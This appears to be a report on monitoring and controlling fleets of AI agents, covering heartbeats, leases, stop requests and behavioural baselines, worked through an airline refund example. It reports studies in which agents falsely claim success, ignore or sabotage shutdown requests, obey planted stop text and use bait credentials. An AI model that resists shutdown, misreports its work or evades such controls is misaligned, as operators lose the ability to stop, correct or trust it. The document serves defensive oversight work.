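An instance that has reported it needs input does not trigger an alert under a two-minute stall limit, even if the customer takes ten minutes to find a passport number.

As with a heartbeat timeout, a shorter limit detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the time between steps follows the log-normal distribution used earlier, with a median of 10 seconds and a mean of 16.5. A fleet of 1,000 busy instances would complete about 5.2 million steps a day, and about 0.034% of them would take longer than five minutes. A five-minute limit would cause about 1,760 false alarms a day. A 25-minute limit would cause only one or two, but a blocked instance could keep a customer waiting for 25 minutes. The draft recommends setting limits for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, since generating images can take far longer than generating text.

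The stall limit misses some stuck tasks. If two agents each delegate a task to the other, both wait forever and neither counts as stalled. The counter also covers the whole agent, so an agent with two open tasks can keep raising it by working on one while the other is stuck. A maximum task duration catches both cases. The agent may declare one when it starts a task, and the server may mark the task as timed out if it is unfinished after that time. This clock keeps running while a task waits, so a refund with a 30-minute limit can time out because a supervisor took 45 minutes to approve it.

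When an agent misses a heartbeat deadline, the ASP server may send it a web request, called an active probe. A reply could mean that only the agent's reporting has failed, but if the main loop sends the heartbeats, it could also mean that the loop is blocked while another part of the program still answers web requests. The probe doesn't help with a stalled agent that keeps sending heartbeats, because the server sends the probe only after a missed deadline.

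### A loop that keeps raising the counter

A progress counter shows activity, which may not bring the task closer to completion. Suppose a customer mistypes a booking code. An instance looks up the code, gets the result "no booking found" and keeps repeating the lookup. Each round takes 15 seconds and includes one model call and one tool call, so the counter rises by eight a minute. After half an hour, it has risen by 240 and the customer still has no answer.

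The harness can detect repeated calls directly. The coding harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts consecutive calls to the same tool with identical arguments. It gives the model a reminder after five such calls, and it ends the run after eight if the calls keep failing in the same way. "No booking found" is a valid result, not a failure, so the airline's instance would get one reminder and could then carry on. If it alternated between two lookups, the count would restart each time and it wouldn't get the reminder.

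*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a broader rule that flags any call repeated within a set number of steps. This would catch the alternating lookups, but it would also flag an instance that has good reason to check several times whether a payment has cleared. Requiring the result to be the same, as in the *DeLoop* definition, removes some of these false alarms, but repeated checks on a pending payment would still be flagged because they return the same result.

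The airline can instead count completed outcomes, such as refunds in the payment system, changes in the booking system and cases that a human employee has accepted. It then doesn't have to judge which calls are repetitive. If 99% of past cases reached an outcome within 40 steps, the airline could set an alert for any case that passes 40 steps without one. The table shows how each check would respond to the looping instance.

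| Check | Setting | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat timeout | 25 seconds | None |
| Stall limit | 2 minutes | None |
| Identical calls | 5 in a row | Reminder to the model after about 75 seconds |
| Steps without an outcome | 40 steps | Alert after 5 minutes |
| Maximum duration | 30 minutes | Task times out after 30 minutes |

About one ordinary case in a hundred would also run past 40 steps, so the airline should respond mildly, for example by offering to connect the customer with a human employee. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to track iteration counts and task completion rates as well as response times and errors.

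A model's own progress reports are a poor substitute for checking outcomes. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required models in simulated telecom support to end each message with a tag for the current stage of the task. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and inspecting the resulting state. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at 87% to 89% of checks after the task was complete, but at only 6% to 12% of mid-task checks. Wrong mid-task tags usually named a stage earlier than the actual one. Setting aside a formatting error, GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task check but at only 48% of checks after completion. An operator who relied on its reports would often think that finished tasks were still open.

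### Test tasks with known answers

An outcome count can show that an instance issued a refund, but not that the amount was right. To check amounts, an operator can give agents test tasks with known answers. The airline could create a fictitious passenger, request a refund in a test copy of its payment system, and compare the amount the agent refunds with the correct one.

Rodrigues (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, used this method for agents that design mechanical parts by writing code. Agents built on four models made 156 attempts at 13 tasks with exact specifications, and claimed to have finished in 98% of them. In 14.1% of attempts, the agent claimed success and produced a valid-looking part that failed at least one check. This share fell to 3.2% when the harness required agents to measure the part before claiming success. The 14.1% figure is uncertain because there were so few tasks,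 with a 95% interval of 5.8% to 24.4%.

The number of test tasks an operator needs depends on how common the fault is. If a fault independently spoils a share *p* of results, the chance that *n* test tasks expose it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the fault appears in 14.1% of tasks, an operator who runs 20 test tasks has a 95% chance of exposing it, but at 1% the same chance requires about 300 tasks. If only one instance in the fleet of 1,000 is faulty, a test can expose the fault only if it runs on that instance.

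The tests can be faulty too. When Rodrigues made the checks stricter and regraded 519 results, 18 changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. Wu found 67 health checks that had passed for months because they ran an empty piece of code. Wu discovered them because he or she routinely tests new checks by deliberately breaking something and confirming that the alarm goes off.

Planted errors may also reveal little in a system with more basic faults. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, put known errors into some of 120 synthetic bundles of audit documents and ran an early-stage agent system on the bundles 220 times. Their monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean runs, because defects in the connections between the system's components hid the difference. The researchers recommend fixing such defects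 before trying to detect errors in individual tasks.

### How often agents loop or fail silently

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI institutes and other public bodies, in which two unnamed models attempted each of 79 hacking exercises ten times. One model made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its attempts, and the other did so in 28.9%. The model that repeated itself more often also solved more of the exercises, 67.5% against 56.5%, so more frequent repetition doesn't necessarily mean a less capable model.

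Among runs of a single model, repetition can be a strong warning sign. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) measured it for a model called Jev on three benchmarks. On the first, Jev repeated steps in 44 of 134 tasks and failed 68% of those 44. On the second, it repeated steps in 64 of 100 tasks and failed 95% of those, and on the third, it repeated steps in 51 of 100 and failed 86% of those. Because Jev still completed some tasks in which it repeated steps, the researchers use repetition as a signal to give the model help rather than as proof of failure.

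Sourati and colleagues compared seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash repeated an identical action in 28% to 29% of runs. Giving models a short working memory instead of their full history made repeated actions more common in all three of the study's model groups. An operator that makes this change to save tokens should watch for more loops across its fleet.

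Measurements of silent failure vary more, partly because researchers count different things. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted code that passed its tests but had security flaws, and confirmed 170 such silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks. Advani studied coding agents in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a final status. This figure is a poor guide to current fleets because it excludes runs that ended without a status and the agents used older models such as GPT-4o. In many of the false successes, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and declared the task done, a pattern that an outcome check would catch.

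Advani also tested whether AI judges could find false successes by reading customer-service conversations. Advani scored each judge by the probability that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's alerts were false, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse.

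Wu's system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 health checks, yet 22 silent incidents occurred in eight weeks. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and people discovered about 70% of them by reading the system's output. Wu selected incidents that automated checks had missed, so the collection doesn't show how many faults the checks caught. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read what the system sends to its user, and does no coding during that time. The airline's staff could do the same with a random sample of conversations from the whole fleet.

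## What a sudden disconnection means and how leases stop a silent agent

When an instance disconnects, the operator may have no record of what it is doing, unlike when it loops or reports false successes. A timeout determines when to raise an alarm, but the operator still doesn't know why the instance went silent. The cause matters because a crashed instance can do no further harm, while a hijacked one may still be issuing refunds.

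### Causes of silence

An instance may fall silent because it crashed, its network failed or the operator shut it down. It may also still be working but unable to report. *Sophos Firewall*, a troubleshooting guide for a security product, describes how an expired certificate can stop heartbeats from reaching the firewall. A faulty update can also break the reporting code, and an attacker who takes over an instance can cut off its reporting. The table shows what the operator would find in records kept outside the instance.

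| Cause of silence | Process on the host | Use of the instance's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Gone | Stops |
| Network fault | Still running | Stops at any system the instance cannot reach |
| Planned shutdown | Gone, with an entry in the deployment log | Stops |
| Expired credential | Still running | Failed attempts if the tools need the same credential, otherwise normal |
| Broken reporting | Still running | Continues as normal |
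| Attacker has cut the reporting | Still running, or replaced by another program | Continues, perhaps for unusual purposes |

Computer security teams have used heartbeats to look for intruders for years. MITRE's *Endpoint Health Beacon* is an entry in D3FEND, a public catalog of defensive techniques. In this technique, endpoints such as laptops and servers regularly send secure messages about their identity, software and configuration, and an interruption may mean that an attacker has compromised the machine. MITRE adds four warnings:

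- The messages need protection against tampering.
- A heartbeat can disappear simply because someone turned off the machine or unplugged it from the network, so detecting a compromise may require other criteria.
- An attacker may be present on the machine without disturbing the heartbeat.
- An attacker may work out the heartbeat's format and keep sending it after taking over the machine.

MITRE based the entry on *Intrusion detection using a heartbeat* (Ray, 2018), a patent owned by the security company Sophos. If a machine's heartbeat stops but a network gateway still receives other traffic from it, the gateway treats the machine as compromised and blocks its traffic. A machine that has crashed or lost power sends no traffic, so it does not trigger the rule.

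Sophos's firewall applies a version of this rule. According to Avanet's *sophos firewall missing heartbeat alerts*, endpoints send a heartbeat every 15 seconds, and the firewall marks an endpoint as missing if it misses three in a row but keeps sending traffic. Harmless events can also trigger the rule. For example, when a laptop switches between a cable and Wi-Fi, its old connection may still produce traffic after the heartbeat has moved to the new one. In *Security heartbeat notification*, a post on Sophos's user forum, a customer describes getting the warning of a possible compromise each time a laptop joined the network, although the laptop's own status was green.

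### How likely a silent instance is to be compromised

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 instances. Each day, 200 of them disconnect for harmless reasons and an attacker compromises one, which has a 50% chance of going silent. On average, the day's silent instances then include 200 harmless cases and half a compromised one, so the probability that a given silent instance is compromised is

0.5 / (200 + 0.5) ≈ 0.25%.

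Silence is still evidence of an attack, because the probability of an attack is about 0.25% for a silent instance and only 0.01% for an instance picked at random. But an operator who investigated every silent instance would find only one attack in about 400 investigations.

Now suppose the operator also checks whether a silent instance's credentials are still in use, and that this is so in 0.1% of harmless cases and 80% of attacks. The average day then produces 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 harmless cases with active credentials and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 compromised ones. For a silent instance whose credentials are still in use, the probability of compromise is

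0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 67%.

About three such cases would occur every five days, few enough for a person to investigate each one. The other silent instances could get an ordinary restart.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 0.1%. An instance with broken reporting keeps using its credentials as usual. If 10 of the 200 harmless cases each day were like this, the probability of compromise would fall from 67% to about 4%. The operator can keep the 0.1% figure low by revoking credentials as part of every planned shutdown and giving instances a second route for their heartbeats. The probability also depends on how common attacks are. With one compromise every 100 days instead of one a day, and the other figures unchanged, it would be about 2%.

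The check also misses 60% of the compromised instances in this example, because half never go silent and a fifth of the silent ones stop using their credentials. Operators therefore have to compare each instance's silence with records that the instance cannot write, such as those of the authorization server and the payment system. They also have to look for intruders among the instances that still report.

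A hijacked instance can keep issuing refunds until someone finishes this comparison. A lease limits the damage because the instance's permission to act expires unless the instance renews it.

### How leases work

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for a system in which workstations keep copies of files from a central server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can safely use its copy without checking with the server. In their example, the lease lasts 10 seconds. A workstation that needs the file again after 5 seconds can use its copy, but after 10 seconds it must first renew the lease. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire before changing the file.

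An agent's lease can cover permission to take certain actions. The airline could require a current lease for every refund and have each instance renew its lease through its heartbeats. An instance that stopped sending heartbeats would lose the permission within seconds, and the airline wouldn't have to reach it or know why it had stopped.

The instance must treat the lease as over before the server does. Otherwise, the server could give a case to a second instance while the first still believes it may pay the customer. Some of the lease has already passed by the time it reaches the holder, and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton therefore calculate the holder's usable term as

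*t*₍holder₎ = max(0, *t*₍server₎ − (*m*₍travel₎ + 2 × *m*₍processing₎) − *ε*),

where *t*₍server₎ is the term that the server grants, *m*₍travel₎ is the time a message spends on the network, *m*₍processing₎ is the time each side needs to handle it, and *ε* is an allowance for clock differences.

The holder usually can't measure how long a message took, but it can count from the moment it sent its request. Suppose an instance requests a lease at 0 seconds, and the server receives the request at 0.3 seconds and grants a 10-second lease. The server treats the lease as ending at 10.3 seconds. The instance counts 10 seconds from its request, subtracts a half-second margin and stops at 9.5 seconds. If it instead counted from when the reply arrived at 0.6 seconds, with no margin, it would continue until 10.6 seconds, and for the last 0.3 seconds two instances could issue the same refund.

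The guarantee can also fail if the server's clock runs fast and ends the lease too soon, or if the holder's clock runs slow and ends it too late. If the instance's clock ran 10% slow, its 9.5 seconds would last almost 10.6 seconds. The opposite errors only make the holder give up early and renew more often. Gray and Cheriton note that the clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as their drift has a known limit and the server states the lease as a duration.

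Short leases need not add much traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis of a recorded workload, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent by 90% compared with having workstations check on every use. Total server traffic was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. A server that restarts after a crash must still honor the leases it granted earlier. If it has lost its records, it can wait as long as the longest lease it grants, which would be 10 seconds for the airline.

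A lease can still expire between the moment an instance checks it and the moment its action takes effect. An instance might check at 9.4 seconds and send a refund request that the payment system processes at 11. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes protocols that recheck an action's conditions at execution and refuse the action if they have changed. The airline's payment system could likewise check the lease before paying the refund.

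Agents that start other agents need leases too. The survey describes a protocol by Deochake and colleagues in which a sub-agent's authority expires within a fixed time after its parent's heartbeats stop. Otherwise, the sub-agent could keep acting on permissions from an agent that no longer exists. *Always-On Agents* finds little research on how to withdraw only part of a delegated authority, or how a withdrawal should spread through several levels of sub-agents.

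Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but not lease holders that break the rules. A hijacked instance can ignore its expired lease, and so can a model trying to finish its task. Something other than the holder therefore has to enforce the expiry.

### Whether agents obey a request to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell its model to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (June 2026), Munirathinam measured how often this works. Each agent had the harmless task of checking a server's disk, memory and load. After its first or second command, it received a notice to issue no more commands and return control to its operator.

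GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, stopped in none of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of the trials, the notice was at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the notice in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none.

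The same study found that agents were more willing to stay out of a system than to leave one they were already using. When a server's login notice prohibited automated access, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, rarely got far enough to see the notice. Munirathinam suggests that an agent gives up little by withdrawing before it has begun its task.

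Newer models comply with stop requests much more often when they can verify who sent them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and gave seven models a tool for verifying the requests' signatures. They ran 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

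In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the agent issued its next command without refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

Without the signature tool, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. The researchers also planted false stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A model that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy for the operator to stop, but an attacker could also halt the airline's fleet by putting such text in a customer's message.

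Even a 1.4% failure rate would leave 14 of the airline's 1,000 instances running after a genuine request to stop. The benchmark tests replayed recorded histories without executing the agents' commands, so they show what the models decided to do but not what damage would have followed. None of these rates applies to an instance that an attacker controls.

An agent may also interfere with a stopping mechanism that it can reach. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarizes more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models. To finish their task, some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The mechanism therefore has to be outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it.

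Munirathinam tested a simple form of this. A program in the harness scanned every tool result for the stop notice and ended the run when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice, across six models, and none of 60 runs without one. The same models stopped voluntarily in only 23% of runs. The program's perfect score follows from its design, since the model never gets another turn. The test therefore mainly shows that the program worked with six models. The program offers no protection if the agent can act outside that harness.

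The operator can also revoke the agent's credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, so that the operator can stop the sub-agents without the agent's cooperation. The paper also describes NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the host machine. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary.

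### A lease system for agents

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, October 27, 2026) describes Enclawed, a system that combines leases with enforcement outside the agent. It is for agents that run simulations on supercomputers, where one command can commit thousands of machine-hours. Metere's company, also called Enclawed, sells the security device the system relies on. The company has published the core software and most of the test scripts but keeps the operator's monitoring program proprietary.

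Each agent runs under a supervisor, a separate program that can pause or kill it. The system works as follows:

1. The supervisor regularly sends a heartbeat that contains a rising sequence number and the status of the machine's security device. The device signs the heartbeat with a key that never leaves it.
2. A group of servers called coordinators checks the heartbeat and grants a lease if the device reports that it is clean. Each sequence number can obtain only one lease, so an attacker gains nothing by sending an old heartbeat again.
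3. The supervisor counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat, using its own clock, and subtracts a safety margin. The lease therefore ends for the agent before it ends for the coordinators.
4. The supervisor checks the lease ten times a second. If the lease has expired, it pauses the agent and every program the agent started, and it resumes them when a new lease arrives. If the device reports tampering or the coordinators expel the agent, the supervisor kills it.

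A heartbeat's signature shows which device signed it, but not whether the agent is behaving well. A program can also ask its supervisor for permission before an irreversible step, such as saving a result. Reversible actions need no lease under these rules, but a paused agent cannot perform them either.

The system uses several coordinators because an attacker who controlled a single lease server could keep renewing the lease of a hijacked agent. The number needed depends on how many may be faulty. Suppose there are *n* coordinators and up to *f* of them have Byzantine faults, so they may lie, stay silent or sign contradictory statements. The group cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* signatures, because the faulty members may never reply. Any two sets of *n* − *f* signers have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common. To prevent two contradictory decisions, at least one of those common members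 must be honest, since an honest member won't sign both. This requires

*n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Tolerating one faulty coordinator therefore requires a group of four, and tolerating two requires seven. Enclawed sets the quorum, the number of signatures a decision needs, at *n* minus (*n* − 1)/3 rounded down. With four coordinators, the quorum is three. Any two sets of three share at least two members, so one faulty coordinator cannot make the group reach contradictory decisions.

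| Coordinators | Signatures needed | Liars tolerated without contradictory decisions | Coordinators that can be down while leases continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Groups of two or three coordinators need every member's signature. This protects them well against dishonest members, but if any one member fails, the leases stop and all the agents pause. Metere considers this the safe way to fail, because an attacker who disables the coordinators can stop the fleet but cannot free an agent from control.

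### How the system performed under attack

Metere first tested the system on a simulation running as 16 processes, without any AI model. The simulation used four coordinators and 6-second leases. The system produced the outcome Metere had specified in each of twelve scenarios, one of which had no attack. Work continued when one coordinator crashed, but when two crashed, all 16 processes paused 3.2 seconds later and resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators restarted. An outsider who replayed 623 recorded heartbeats obtained no leases, and a forged report of tampering did not get a healthy process expelled.

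Two scenarios each put two dishonest coordinators in a group of four, more than the group is meant to tolerate. In one, the two signed contradictory decisions. Their signatures proved the misconduct, and the group expelled both while the other two kept working. In the other, the two withheld their signatures from honest decisions, so the group could no longer grant leases and all 16 processes paused. The system could not expel them automatically, because a missing signature does not prove misconduct, and it had to wait for an operator.

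The test with agents used 16 copies of an agent based on Gemma 4, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Metere shut down two of the four coordinators while the agents were working. The leases lasted 10 seconds, and all 16 agents and the four simulations then running paused between 7.8 and 7.9 seconds after the shutdown. One request already sent to the model completed, but the agents sent no others during the 10 seconds they were all paused. They resumed about 2 seconds after the coordinators restarted. In a separate test, Metere mimicked the removal of one agent's security device. That agent's simulation was gone within 58 milliseconds, and the other 15 agents finished normally.

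Running real agents also exposed defects that earlier tests had missed. In one version, the supervisor's signals reached the agent but not the simulation it had launched, so pausing the agent could have left the simulation running. The airline would need to check for the same problem wherever an instance can start background jobs on another machine.

The tests used only attacks that followed fixed scripts, and everything ran on one computer, so they do not show how the system handles slow or unreliable networks. By default, the supervisor runs under the same user account as the agent's job, so an intruder who controls that account can stop the supervisor and leave the agent running without a lease. The coordinators remove the agent from the group once it has gone long enough without renewing, but nothing pauses it. Other systems must then refuse its requests, which is another reason for the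 airline's payment system to check leases itself.

A lease also doesn't measure the quality of an agent's work. A separate part of Enclawed checks the commands agents use to launch simulations. Across five runs, it blocked all 24 launches prompted by hostile instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. But in the last complete run of the main task, all 16 agents held valid leases throughout, and only 5 of them reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation's log.

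### The cost of stopping working agents

Any automatic stop will sometimes interrupt an instance that is doing nothing wrong. In *random missing heartbeats blocking internet access*, a Sophos customer describes heartbeats that disappeared for 1 to 10 seconds at random times of day. Each gap interrupted the affected computer's internet connection, and office programs sometimes asked users to sign in again or saved documents locally.

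Enclawed had a similar problem when about 28 processes tried to renew their leases at once through one security device. The device can sign about 20 requests a second, so some requests expired in the queue and eight processes paused for about a second. If each of the 20 instances on one of the airline's machines sent a heartbeat every second, they would use this device's entire capacity. A heartbeat every 5 seconds would use a fifth of it.

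In the fleet of 10,000 instances, most of the 200 harmless disconnections may be crashes or planned shutdowns, and revoking the permissions of an instance that no longer runs does almost no harm. But if 20 instances a day are silent and still working, killing them loses 20 unfinished conversations, while pausing them delays 20 customers. Pausing is therefore a better response to silence alone, because the operator can undo it. Stronger evidence, such as a refund issued after the heartbeats stopped, can justify revoking credentials.

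Even evidence that looks strong can point to an innocent agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested canary credentials, which are fake credentials planted to expose anyone who uses them. The defense revoked an agent's access the first time the agent used one. It caught three attacking agents within a minute of serving them the bait and denied their next 58 requests. In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but used a "leaked" credential from a debugging page instead, and it lost its access too. Each agent had its own signed identity, so revoking one did not affect the others.

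A lease's length determines how long an instance can act after it falls silent and how long an outage the fleet can survive. With a 10-second lease, a silent hijacked instance can act for less than 10 seconds, but a 30-second failure of the lease server stops every instance. With a 10-minute lease, the fleet can keep working through most of a 10-minute failure, but a hijacked instance that issues a refund every 15 seconds could issue 40 before its lease expired. The airline could require a 10-second lease for refunds and a 10-minute lease for looking up bookings, so that a short failure would delay refunds while conversations continued.

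### When the monitor goes silent

If a monitor sends messages only when it finds a problem, staff can't tell a crashed monitor from a day without problems. The operator can have the monitor send heartbeats to a second system that runs on separate machines and has its own way of contacting staff. The airline could also test the whole path from missing heartbeat to alarm by shutting down a test instance every hour and checking that the alarm reaches the person on duty.

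Instances can also detect when the monitor goes silent. Formant's *Handle disconnections safely*, a guide for people who control robots remotely, describes a heartbeat sent from the operator to the robot. If the heartbeat stalls, software on the robot can react at once, for example by shutting down safely. Leases have a similar effect, since an instance loses its permission to act if its lease isn't renewed.

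This means the lease server can cause the whole fleet to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes such a failure on October 19 and 20, 2025. Amazon's cloud service uses leases to manage the physical servers that host its customers' virtual machines. The program that renews these leases relied on the DynamoDB database. When the database became unreachable at 11:48 p.m., renewals began to fail, and leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, because a server needed a lease only for changes such as starting a new virtual machine.

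After the database recovered at 2:25 a.m., so many servers needed new leases that attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted some of the lease managers, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. The airline could reduce this risk by spreading renewals over time and making instances wait longer after each failed attempt.

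Later that morning, a health-checking system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Its checks then failed on healthy equipment, which it repeatedly removed and restored. Engineers turned off one form of automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. so that all the healthy equipment could return to service. AWS has since planned to limit how much capacity such failures can remove at once. A similar limit on how many instances a monitor may kill would protect the airline from a faulty monitor, but it would slow the response if an attacker had taken over much of the fleet.

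Expired credentials caused a longer outage in Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. Some of its machines could not refresh their credentials, so an automatic process tried to replace those machines. The process could not start the replacements, and the affected customers' databases stayed unavailable. Operators restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than a day after the database fault had ended.

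Enclawed avoids one form of this problem by measuring how long an agent has gone without a lease in ledger entries rather than minutes. The coordinators normally add an entry every second, but they add none when too few of them are running. A long coordinator outage therefore pauses the agents but does not permanently expel them, and they can continue once the coordinators return.

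## Detecting unusual behavior in the records of many agents

An instance that keeps sending heartbeats keeps its lease, even if it is emailing customers' details to a stranger. To find such an instance, the operator has to compare each instance's behavior with what is normal for instances doing the same job. This comparison relies mainly on the traces that the harness writes.

### What a trace contains

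OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what a harness should record about each model call. The record must include the operation and the provider, and should include the reason the model stopped generating. It also covers the model, conversation, token counts and errors. The requested model and the model that responded have separate fields, so an operator may be able to notice a substitution.

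A simplified trace of one refund conversation might look like this:

| Start | Step | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Model call | 1,900 tokens read, 60 written |
| 2.1 s | Booking lookup | Completed in 0.4 s |
| 2.5 s | Model call | 2,400 tokens read, 80 written |
| 4.9 s | Refund | Timeout error after 10 s |
| 14.9 s | Model call | 2,500 tokens read, 70 written |
| 17.2 s | Refund | Completed in 0.6 s |
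| 17.8 s | Model call | 2,600 tokens read, 180 written |
| 21.0 s | Email | Completed in 0.3 s |

A detector reduces this to a few numbers and labels, called features. Google Cloud, for example, derives the number of model calls and total token use from traces. Here the agent made four model calls and four tool calls in about 21 seconds and used 9,790 tokens. The tool sequence was lookup, refund, refund, email, with one retry. The retry is worth checking because the first refund may have gone through even though the reply never arrived.

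The destination of the agent's data and the permissions the agent used are useful features, but they are harder to get from a trace. The server address in a model-call span identifies the AI service, so the airline has to get an email's recipient from the tool call's arguments or the mail gateway. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the conventions identify which build of an agent ran but not who authorized it or under what limits, so the airline needs its authorization server's records for that information.

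The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the provider, and 1.41 required the names of tool spans to include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep producing its old format by default, so one fleet can contain several formats. If half the airline's instances get a new version of the recording software, a detector may flag all of those instances for using unfamiliar tools. The airline can avoid this by converting every record to one format before comparing them.

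### Building a baseline for each role

A baseline is the range of behavior that past records show to be normal. Products differ in whose records they use. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies* describes normal ranges calculated from the last 30 days for measures such as how often an agent runs and how long its model takes to answer. SecureAuth's *Anomalies* describes a system that compares each user with their own history and flags sudden spending, new tools or models, and activity at hours the user has never worked.

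Each agent role should usually have its own baseline. Suppose the airline splits its fleet, so that 900 instances only answer questions and 100 handle refunds. The refund instances issue 20 refunds an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the others issue none. The whole fleet averages 2 refunds an hour, with a standard deviation of about 6. If a question-answering instance starts issuing 10 refunds an hour, it is only 1.3 standard deviations above the fleet's mean, which is unremarkable, even though a single refund is abnormal for its role.

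The order of tool calls needs a different kind of baseline. Suppose that in past sessions, the tool call after a completed refund was an email 90% of the time, a booking lookup 9.9% of the time and another refund 0.1% of the time. A session with three refunds in a row contains two of the rare refund-to-refund steps. Multiplying their probabilities gives one in a million, but the true chance is much higher because the steps are not independent. For example, a family canceling five tickets can produce five refunds in a row. A detector that treats such products as exact probabilities will raise far more false alarms than expected.

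Boston and colleagues monitored an agent system for auditing documents and measured unusualness in standard deviations from the mean. They set the alert threshold at 2 for most measures, which about 2.3% of values would exceed if they followed a bell curve. They set it at 3 for timings, which often have a long tail of slow cases. When they compared one run with the others, they calculated the mean and standard deviation without that run, because an extreme value inflates both and so looks less unusual than it is.

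The effect is large in small groups. In a group of ten, no value can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean if both figures are calculated with that value included. Boston and colleagues compared each document with all ten documents in its run, including itself. This may be why one of their timing checks, which had a limit of 3 standard deviations, raised no alerts in 220 runs.

Adding features also adds false alarms. If a detector checks six independent features and each flags 2.3% of ordinary sessions, about 13% of ordinary sessions will trip at least one. To flag only 1% in total, the airline would have to raise the limit to about 2.9 standard deviations for each feature, and it would then miss smaller deviations.

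### Updating a baseline without absorbing slow misbehavior

A baseline has to change, because fares rise and customers cancel more flights in a snowy month. But if it updates automatically, misbehavior can become part of it. Suppose the fleet's average refund is $200, with a day-to-day standard deviation of $10, and corrupted notes in the agents' memory make the average grow by 1% a day. After 70 days, it would have doubled. A baseline calculated from the last 30 days would rise too, and the steady growth would increase the standard deviation over those days, widening the range that counts as normal. On a typical day, the average refund would be less than two of these larger standard deviations above the baseline.

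One remedy is to keep a second, fixed baseline from a period that people have reviewed. The average refund rises more than three standard deviations above a fixed mean of $200 on day 15, at about $232. A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, detects the drift sooner because it adds up small deviations. Each day the monitor takes the day's deviation in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which has a minimum of zero. It raises an alert when the total passes 5. Ignoring random variation, that happens on day 9.

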